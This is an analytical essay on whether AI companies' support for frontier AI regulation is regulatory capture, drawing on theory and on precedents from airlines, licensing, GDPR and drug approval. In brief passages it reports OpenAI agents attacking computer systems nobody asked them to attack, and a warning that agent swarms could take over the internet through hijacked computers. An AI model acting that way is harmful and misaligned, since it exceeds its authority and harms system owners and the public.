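In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper offered another explanation for why business wins some conflicts and loses others. He studied company takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that managers usually got what they wanted when the public paid little attention. Most politicians neither knew nor cared about the subject, so they deferred to managers' expertise and left much of the work to informal groups in which business was well represented. Executive pay attracted more public anger, which gave politicians more reason to defy managers. Culpepper can explain changes in business influence that a purely structural theory cannot, because public attention may rise and fall while a country's dependence on investment stays the same.

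If his argument is right, AI companies should have found it harder to get their way after the 2026 US elections, in which AI was prominent and voters chose a Congress wary of it. Trahan's switch to floor preemption in the FRONTIER Act, 16 days after the vote, fits that prediction. But this was one sponsor's change of position, not a law, and she may have had other reasons for it. The White House Accord is evidence against his argument, because AI was already in the news in September and the companies still obtained a voluntary agreement that one of their executives had drafted.

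Culpepper's theory also suggests that companies would turn next to the details of regulation, where they could still win after losing the public argument. A vote on whether to regulate AI at all now attracts attention, but few people will follow an under secretary's decision to raise a revenue threshold, or a committee's discussion of which tests count as best practice. Voters may also care about a different part of the subject. Someone who votes against a candidate because a data centre has raised local electricity bills has expressed no view on who should audit a frontier model, and legislators may leave that question to the few people who have a view on it.

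## The view that industry support for AI rules is not capture

Few people have firm views on auditing frontier models. Some of them work for the developers, and they may be right about what the law should require. The public-interest theory of regulation holds that governments make rules because markets cause harm that buyers and sellers have no reason to prevent. A company may support such a rule because its leaders fear the harm, or because they don't want to lose business to a competitor that takes more risks. Either way, the company may influence the law and benefit from it, but by Carpenter's standard this is capture only if policy has moved away from the public interest.

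### Harms that no single firm can afford to prevent

The economist Arthur Pigou laid much of the theory's foundation in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A factory that fills a town with smoke doesn't pay for the illness it causes, so it produces more smoke than it would if it had to. A tax or a rule can correct this. A frontier developer is in a similar position if its model helps someone spread a disease, because most of the victims would not be its customers and it could never afford to compensate them all.

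Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready and could spend three more months testing it. If they release at the same time, early or late, each earns $8 billion before the cost of accidents. If only one waits, the other takes $6 billion of its profit. Rushing costs a developer $3 billion on average in repairs and lawsuits, and costs the public another $10 billion in uncompensated harm.

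| | Firm B waits | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A earns $8bn, B earns $8bn, public loses nothing | A earns $2bn, B earns $11bn, public loses $10bn |
| **Firm A rushes** | A earns $11bn, B earns $2bn, public loses $10bn | A earns $5bn, B earns $5bn, public loses $20bn |

Firm A earns $3 billion more by rushing, whatever Firm B does. The same is true of Firm B, so both rush, and each earns $5 billion instead of the $8 billion it would earn if both waited. If a law fined a rushed release more than $3 billion, both firms would wait, both would earn more, and the public would avoid $20 billion of harm. Either firm could honestly ask for this law while refusing to wait without it. New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation would be too small to change either firm's choice.

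Firms in a cartel would have the same payoffs. Suppose that rushed models harm nobody, that the $3 billion is what each firm spends on extra computing to keep up, and that customers lose $4 billion if they get better models three months late. The law still raises each firm's profit from $5 billion to $8 billion, but now at the public's expense. Whether a rule is collusion therefore depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs customers, which can't be inferred from the companies' profits alone. The rule also works less well if a third developer, perhaps in another country, can ignore it and take customers from the two that wait.

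### Wilson's four types of regulatory politics

Posner complained in a 1974 article that the public-interest theory did not explain how a public need becomes a law. The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave part of an explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He classified policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many get the benefits.

| Type of politics | Who bears the costs | Who gets the benefits | Familiar example | Possible AI example |
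|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many | Few | Limits on new airlines | A costly licence for every developer, however small |
| Interest-group | Few | Few | Labour law that sets unions against employers | Limits on open-weight models that help closed developers |
| Entrepreneurial | Few | Many | Car safety standards | Safety duties for the largest developers |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | State pensions | A testing agency funded from general taxes |

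Stigler's theory describes client politics, in which the winners organise with little resistance from the losers, who hardly notice. Laws should be harder to pass in entrepreneurial politics, because the few companies they burden will fight them with little resistance from the many people who benefit. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled advocate who could mobilise the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. A scandal can also help. California's and New York's frontier AI laws are mostly examples of entrepreneurial politics, because their stricter duties apply only to large developers.

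In entrepreneurial politics, the companies that would pay for a law usually oppose it. Some AI developers have asked for a safety law, and the payoff table can explain why if each fears being the only one to wait. But whether such a law counts as entrepreneurial politics depends on its details and on disputed facts. A low compute threshold could turn it into client politics, and someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible will see few public benefits in any version.

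### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

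- Developers admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Some forms of the second would need government support because they raise legal problems. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the same reasoning as in the payoff table.

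On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes most of the detail. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), explains the waiting period and the last principle more fully.

- **Risk assessment:** Developers assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
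- **Testing:** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models and can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- **Speed limit:** Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
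- **Pacing:** The government can block a model whose abilities pass a set level if its safeguards have not improved to match.

Two of his other positions count against the critics' view that Anthropic wants weak rules. He wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards, so states could go further in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes both passages and agrees with them. The liability passage also addresses Erickson's complaint that the September essay left the subject out.

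It is less clear which companies the law would cover. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes Amodei as saying that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". But in October, Sacks said that a draft bill by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would qualify. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, and a critic quoted in Hot Air puts today's most advanced models at about 10²⁷. Even with the lower threshold, a revenue test could exempt start-ups.

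On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He asked for testing standards, independent assessments, security protections and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He did not name a federal bill, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

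NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the company's call for regulation as a reversal of its earlier resistance, although Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI said the rules should cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and should not restrict open ones. If Congress followed that advice, the law would not shut out open-weight developers, who would be the most likely victims if regulation worked as a barrier to entry.

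Companies can also prefer a law because it is more predictable than an official's improvised decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. This is a selfish reason to want rules, but the rules need not be bad for the public.

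### Which steps have cost the companies something

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would not be worth taking for someone insincere. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to a developer. A developer that wants only the reputation will publish an essay, which costs almost nothing, but will not accept a delay that costs $1 billion. A developer that accepts the delay probably cares about safety or expects some other return.

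Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is probably its decision to delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it chose to wait, and one critic quoted in Hot Air suggests that it had missed its schedule. An embedded evaluator could check the original plan. The company's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed.

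Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, delaying some launches. Actualno reports that the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, so the pause may do it little harm unless it lasts. Competitors have kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

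Other steps are easier to reverse. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior people who worked on making models more capable. This slows its main business, but it could move them back at any time. It also now waits 14 days before a new frontier model can help with research on later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. A sincere company might choose a short wait because a longer one would hurt it too much while its rivals carried on, but so might a company that wanted only good publicity, so outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's motives from it.

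Both companies have started to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. Mowshowitz says neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. A developer that hosts evaluators risks a damaging report, which is more likely if it does not control who they are or how they are paid.

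OpenAI gave up little by endorsing four California bills in September. The bills had already reached Governor Newsom, and he signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the announcement. SB 813 does not itself oblige developers to hire auditors, according to Diario TI, and AB 1405's requirement to use registered auditors starts only in 2029. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four, so the endorsement was still a change of position. Meanwhile its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a political campaign for industry-friendly policies, which cost more than the endorsement and signals the opposite position.

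Anthropic's lobbying is also hard to reconcile with its chief executive's essays. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, says the only federal bill the company has supported is the draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), that draft would have preempted some state laws and let the government block models only if they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft angered safety advocates and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

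The November essay is stricter on both points. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have found it easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. Bullock proposes that someone write the law Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. The money and staff time Anthropic spent on such a bill would be better evidence of its position than anything it has published so far.

### Critics who see a cartel and critics who want a ban

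Sacks objected to the plan for an industry-backed testing body before Amodei's first essay. In August 2026 he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for approval, China would win and the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a related objection to the November essay, arguing that incumbents would write the rules and that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who enforced them.

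Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, said after the September essay that calls for stricter safety could help the leading developers stay ahead. Lawyers warned that a joint slowdown might break American competition law, since companies that agree to produce less are normally a cartel. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Amodei suggested a legal exemption for cooperation on safety, but Lehane thought it was unnecessary.

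Anthropic's willingness to obey the same rules as its competitors does not disprove the cartel theory, because cartels also need someone to punish members that cheat. The form of the rule is more informative. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to capping computing power. A cap would hold back every developer, however careful, much like a cartel's production quota. Under Amodei's plan, a developer that met the safety requirements could go ahead, so a rival with better safeguards could overtake Anthropic. This counts against the cartel theory unless the requirements copy what Anthropic already does.

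Other critics think the plan would permit far too much. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator in a car heading for a cliff, when the driver should brake. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build the technology first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely.

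Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, said nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Even if each new model had to wait 60 days before helping to build a better one, there could be up to six rounds of improvement in a year, compared with four at 90 days and 26 at Anthropic's present 14 days. If each round doubled the speed of research, six rounds would multiply it by 64. The real gain may be far smaller, and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait. But developers could try to avoid the wait by releasing models in steps too small to count as significantly more capable.

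Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could continue as before with "a stamp of approval". That would be corrosive capture, even if the rules looked strict. A ban on models that surpass human abilities would avoid this, but officials would still need a way to identify those models.

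### How the capture charge can help to defeat regulation

Few voters will sympathise with a company that opposes a safety law because compliance would cost it money. If the company says the law is a plot by larger companies, it can present its own interest as a defence of competition. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists can therefore appear on the side of deregulation too, when people who sincerely fear monopoly lend respectability to investors who would profit from having no law.

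The charge of capture is especially useful because it needs little evidence. Almost any safety rule imposes costs, and large companies can nearly always bear them more easily than small ones. If that proved capture, governments could hardly regulate any industry with companies of different sizes, including aviation and medicine. Critics should also have to show that the barrier to smaller companies is larger than the safety benefit justifies, or that a different rule would give the same protection with less harm to competition.

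The accusers' sincerity can be judged by how they respond to a bill that meets their objection. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies. If Anthropic raises the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, and Sacks then drops his opposition, he was probably worried about start-ups. If he still calls the bill capture, he objects to something else. OpenAI's promise to spare small firms and open models did not satisfy critics close to the White House, who said the companies wanted to protect their dominance. These critics may oppose regulation in general or doubt that the exemptions would survive in a final law.

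### When motives matter

A person's motive for making a claim does not determine whether it is true. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic might profit if legislators believed him, and Andreessen's firm might profit if they didn't. Security researchers can test the claim by measuring what agents can do, regardless of who would profit.

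A motive does affect how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a company would very probably warn of the danger whether or not it existed, the reader learns nothing from the warning and should keep the estimate at 20 per cent. If the company would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real but only 30 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the warning should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent. A profit motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it is not a reason to think the danger less likely than before.

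Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as Anthropic's explanation for its six-week delay or a developer's account of its unpublished tests. They also matter when a company helps draft the details of a law. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and one of 10²⁶ can both sound reasonable to a legislator who has never trained a model, but the choice may determine which companies have to comply. The legislator should ask who gains from the lower figure and get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the choice.

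## Do licences and compliance costs keep competitors out?

Frontier AI laws are too new to offer much evidence, since California's had been in force for less than a year by December 2026, so a legislator could start with industries that governments have regulated for decades. In American aviation, the regulator plainly kept competitors out. In other industries, economists disagree about how many competitors a law removed, and some of the products that disappeared may have been worthless or dangerous.

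### Airlines

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The 16 "trunk" airlines that already flew the main routes kept them. By 1974 only 10 remained, although 79 companies had applied to join them, according to *Airline Deregulation* (2006) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* says the 79 applications came after 1950 and that the board granted none. Another 86 airlines entered the industry without the certificate required for major interstate routes.

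Trunk airlines also had trouble competing with one another. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) explains that an airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. In 1958 a single airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together had that share on another 57. Weak demand cannot explain the lack of entrants, because passenger numbers grew by about 14 to 16 per cent a year between 1938 and 1977.

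The board itself turned the applicants away, so their absence is easy to attribute to regulation, but the effect on fares is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from flights within a single state, which the board did not control. In 1965 Michael Levine found that the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines, using the same kind of aircraft, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter.

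The protected airlines did not keep much of the extra money. They could not compete on price, so they added flights and bought newer aircraft, and by the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. Studies of wages after deregulation suggest that protection had also raised employees' pay, by perhaps 10 to 15 per cent. An entry barrier can therefore cost customers a great deal while the firms it protects earn ordinary profits, so modest profits at the leading AI companies would not prove that the rules governing them were harmless.

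Congress ended the controls in 1978. GAO (1985) counted 30 interstate airlines that year and 37 in 1984, and found that the larger ones were losing passengers to smaller newcomers. Fares fell too, but no faster than before. After inflation, average revenue per passenger-mile dropped by 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before deregulation and 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after.

Borenstein and Rose therefore asked what fares would have been under the board's old formula. Actual fares in 2011 were about 26 per cent lower than the formula's, which saved passengers roughly $31 billion that year. But the formula was based on planes flying 55 per cent full, and in 2011 they were 83 per cent full. If four-fifths of a flight's cost is the same however many people are on board, spreading it over the extra passengers lowers the formula's fare by 27 per cent, and the saving disappears. That adjustment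 may go too far, since competition on price probably helped to fill the planes. The comparison with California is firmer evidence that the board raised fares than any evidence from after 1978.

### Occupational licences

A licence for electricians or opticians does not limit their numbers, since anyone who completes the training and passes the exam can work. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) measures how many people such a requirement keeps out, using occupations that some states license and others do not. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. The paper uses survey data to compare the share of workers who are licensed in each occupation and state with the normal share for that occupation and for that state, and then looks for matching differences in pay and employment.

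They estimate that licensing an entire occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent. Customers value the better-trained workers, but this offsets only 80 per cent of the higher prices. Workers' higher pay covers only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers gain from the occupation, and workers bear 70 per cent of the loss. Existing workers may avoid this loss, since new licensing laws often exempt them from the training.

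These figures measure the effect of the law only if states' decisions to license are unrelated to other influences on employment. If states tend to license an occupation where demand for it is weak, the figures would overstate how much licensing reduces employment.

The result also applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses doctors, so Kleiner and Soltas had no unlicensed doctors to compare them with. When they extrapolated to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that a licence raises what customers will pay by about 50 per cent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer. The main argument for licensing AI developers is that a catastrophe would harm people who aren't their customers, so the 12 per cent loss is no guide to the overall value of an AI licence. The fall in employment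 is more relevant, because it suggests that a test of competence can keep many people out even when the number of licences is unlimited.

### The European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data but doesn't require them to hold a licence. Companies that break it can be fined up to 4 per cent of their global revenue. The EU began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the GDPR's effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

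One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where vendor use was still down 6 per cent and concentration still up 6.3 per cent.

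The law very probably caused the sudden change, because three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years and might have grown further without the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no comparable websites that the law didn't affect. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they no longer expected punishment.

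Small vendors lost business here because their customers feared legal trouble, whether or not the vendors could afford to comply. Similarly, a bank unsure what an AI law requires might buy from the developer with the largest legal department, even if the law exempts smaller developers.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2 per cent. They estimated that the missing apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

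Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the figure for app exits. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then removed many outdated ones. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total in its store fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million that summer.

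This criticism applies less to the finding on entry, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have caused the drop. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already left the market, so it may understate the effect. It is good evidence that the law stopped some products, but it doesn't show that the law stopped half of them.

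The GDPR applies to very small companies, unlike the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed. Its record is therefore a better guide to an AI law with no exemption for small developers than to those laws.

### Railways and meatpacking

These studies measure what a law did to competitors, but not whether the leading companies wanted it. Gabriel Kolko examined that question in his histories of the railways and meatpacking. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he described how American railways tried to end price wars by forming pools to divide traffic or revenue among themselves. The pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and many executives came to hope that the federal government would keep rates stable. In Kolko's account, federal regulation from 1887 onwards largely served their purposes.

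Other historians replied that the railways got much they did not want. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools. Edward Purcell found in 1967 that merchants, farmers and other shippers had pressed for regulation for their own reasons. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission later held rates so low that the railways could not raise enough capital. The commission also had no power over the building of new lines until 1920, so the 1887 Act did not give the railways control of entry.

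Kolko's account of meatpacking, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), is closer to the charge against AI companies. The largest packers had accepted federal inspection in the 1890s because European governments were restricting American meat. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 extended inspection to smaller packers that sold across state lines. Kolko argued that the large packers welcomed this because inspection reassured customers and imposed costs on competitors.

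James Harvey Young's *The Pig That Fell into the Privy* (1985) gives more weight to public disgust after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and to pressure from President Theodore Roosevelt. The packers' allies in Congress fought the Senate's version of the bill and ensured that taxpayers paid for the inspectors and that packers did not have to print dates on cans. Free inspection helped small packers too, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to shut them out. The large packers seem to have supported regulation because they wanted the government's stamp on their meat, while trying to weaken it to keep their costs as low as possible.

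### Drug approval

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for a law that would let officials block an AI model. Before 1962 an American company could generally sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection to its safety within a set period. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

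Sam Peltzman tested the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used earlier sales to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly ineffective, and estimated that the net loss to patients was similar to that from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

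Comparing the years before and after the law cannot separate its effect from other changes in the 1960s, such as a shortage of promising compounds. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have had the same decline as Britain, American regulation accounts for a further halving. Thomas reported in 1990 that small American companies had suffered much more than large ones, which gained some sales because they had fewer competitors.

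Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows that drug regulation can favour large, established companies in the way they would have lobbied for, even if they have no influence over the regulator. In his model, the regulator wants to approve good drugs and protect its reputation, and it learns about each drug as evidence arrives. A company with a long record of reliable applications starts with more of the regulator's trust, so it needs less new evidence for approval. The regulator also reviews the first drug for a disease faster than the fifth, because patients with no treatment press harder for a decision.

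Suppose a regulator approves a product once it is 95 per cent sure that the product is safe. From past experience, it starts out 90 per cent sure that an established company's product is safe, but only 60 per cent sure about a newcomer's. If each successful test triples the odds that a product is safe, the established company needs one test and the newcomer needs three. The regulator applies the same standard to both, but the newcomer waits longer and pays three times as much for testing.

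An AI testing agency would probably develop the same bias, because it would know the models, staff and methods of the companies it dealt with every month. Faster approvals for those companies would be a barrier to entry but would not prove capture. Proving capture would require evidence that the agency demanded more tests from newcomers than its uncertainty about them justified, and that the established companies had caused this.

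### What compliance with AI laws might cost

Most published estimates for the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, not frontier models. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 high-risk system, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total increase of 5 to 9 per cent.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes donations from technology companies, published a much higher figure that year. He estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of that was for a quality-management system, a set of documented procedures for checking a company's work. Researchers at the Centre for European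 Policy Studies, who had helped to prepare the Commission's figures, objected that many businesses already had such procedures and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk. Both sets of figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law that had no rules for general-purpose models.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI chatbots to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, one of the state frontier laws. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Even at the higher figure, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.1 per cent of it on compliance.

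The method is rough, and New York has since amended the law and added a charge for the regulator's costs. Still, the true cost would have to be about 35 times the estimate to reach the $20 million fixed cost in the earlier illustration. The outside audits in the federal FRONTIER Act could make complying with it much more expensive for large developers.

### Which developers pass the thresholds

California and New York apply their stricter duties only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Few developers disclose how much computing they use, so any list of the developers covered relies partly on inference.

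| Developer | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Very probably | Yes |
| xAI | Very probably | Yes, with affiliates such as the social network X |
| Meta | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba | Not disclosed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not with its 2024 model V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ | Not disclosed |
| Mistral, Cohere | Not disclosed | Not in 2025 |
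| Safe Superintelligence | Not disclosed | No; it had no product in 2025 |

At least four of the world's richest AI developers are almost certainly subject to the stricter duties, and no start-up in the table clearly is. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and could probably afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but without revenue it would be subject only to the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. The claim that these laws keep out start-ups is therefore weak at present.

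The argument that licences and compliance costs keep competitors out may become stronger as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $35 million in five years and $9 million in ten. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Sacks said was in Anthropic's draft bill, would cover runs that cost about $14 million today.

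Fixed thresholds can also miss capable models, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. Several earlier thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. The paper puts efficiency gains in AI methods at about 400 per cent a year. If that means each operation achieves five times as much, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed threshold could then burden a company training a large but ordinary model while exempting one training a smaller and more dangerous model.

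The paper proposes regulating companies instead of models, which would also cover their research practices and internal systems. The revenue test in the state laws already partly does this, and it will keep protecting small companies no matter how cheap computing becomes.

Legislators can also raise the threshold. California's law requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Dickinson is sceptical of such updating because rule-making procedures have become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid changing their rules. The legislature must still approve any recommended change, so a threshold could stay in place long after the agency thinks it is too low.

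### Developers that publish their models

Open-weight developers should be assessed separately because cost is not their main difficulty. They can write a safety framework, publish a report and disclose incidents as easily as other developers, so the current requirements in California and New York do not exclude them. The EU AI Act also exempts them from some documentation, unless their model passes the stricter tier's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

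A duty to monitor or withdraw a model can be impossible for open-weight developers to meet, because they don't control the copies other people download. An early version of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down. After open-weight developers objected, the bill's sponsor limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The change made compliance possible, but it also meant that the safeguard would not have covered downloaded copies.

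A testing agency that judges models by their likely harm after release may approve a closed model and block an open-weight one, even if both can give equally useful instructions for making a weapon. Suppose the safeguards on each model block 999 of every 1,000 such requests. The closed model's developer can offer that result as evidence of safety, but the open-weight model's developer cannot, because users can remove the safeguards.

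The open-weight developer could try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that this made it harder to teach a model dangerous biology later. This filtering gives less protection if a user can supply the missing documents.

Such a decision would keep out a competitor. It would serve the public only if the danger outweighed what open models contribute to competition and research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweigh their additional risks for now, but that this could change.

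Smaller companies could lose from such a rule even if it exempted them. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies publish for free. If Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, those start-ups would have to pay for a closed model or use a weaker one. In 2024, Meta withheld a new image-interpreting Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about the use of personal data for training, and Meta could easily have afforded to comply.

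### Which licences resemble which precedent

"Licensing" can mean a limit on the number of companies, a test of the company or a test of each product. Its effect on competition depends on the grounds on which an official may refuse a licence.

| Design | Grounds for refusal | Precedent | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on entrants | The market has enough firms | Civil Aeronautics Board | None of the main laws or bills; a fixed number of training permits would qualify |
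| Test of competence | The applicant lacks skill or safeguards | Occupational licences | FRONTIER Act licences for verification organisations |
| Approval of each product | The product is too dangerous or unproven | FDA drug approval | Amodei's plan for tests that can block a model |

Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency could have become any of the three, depending on how Congress wrote it. New York's disclosure filing is milder than all three.

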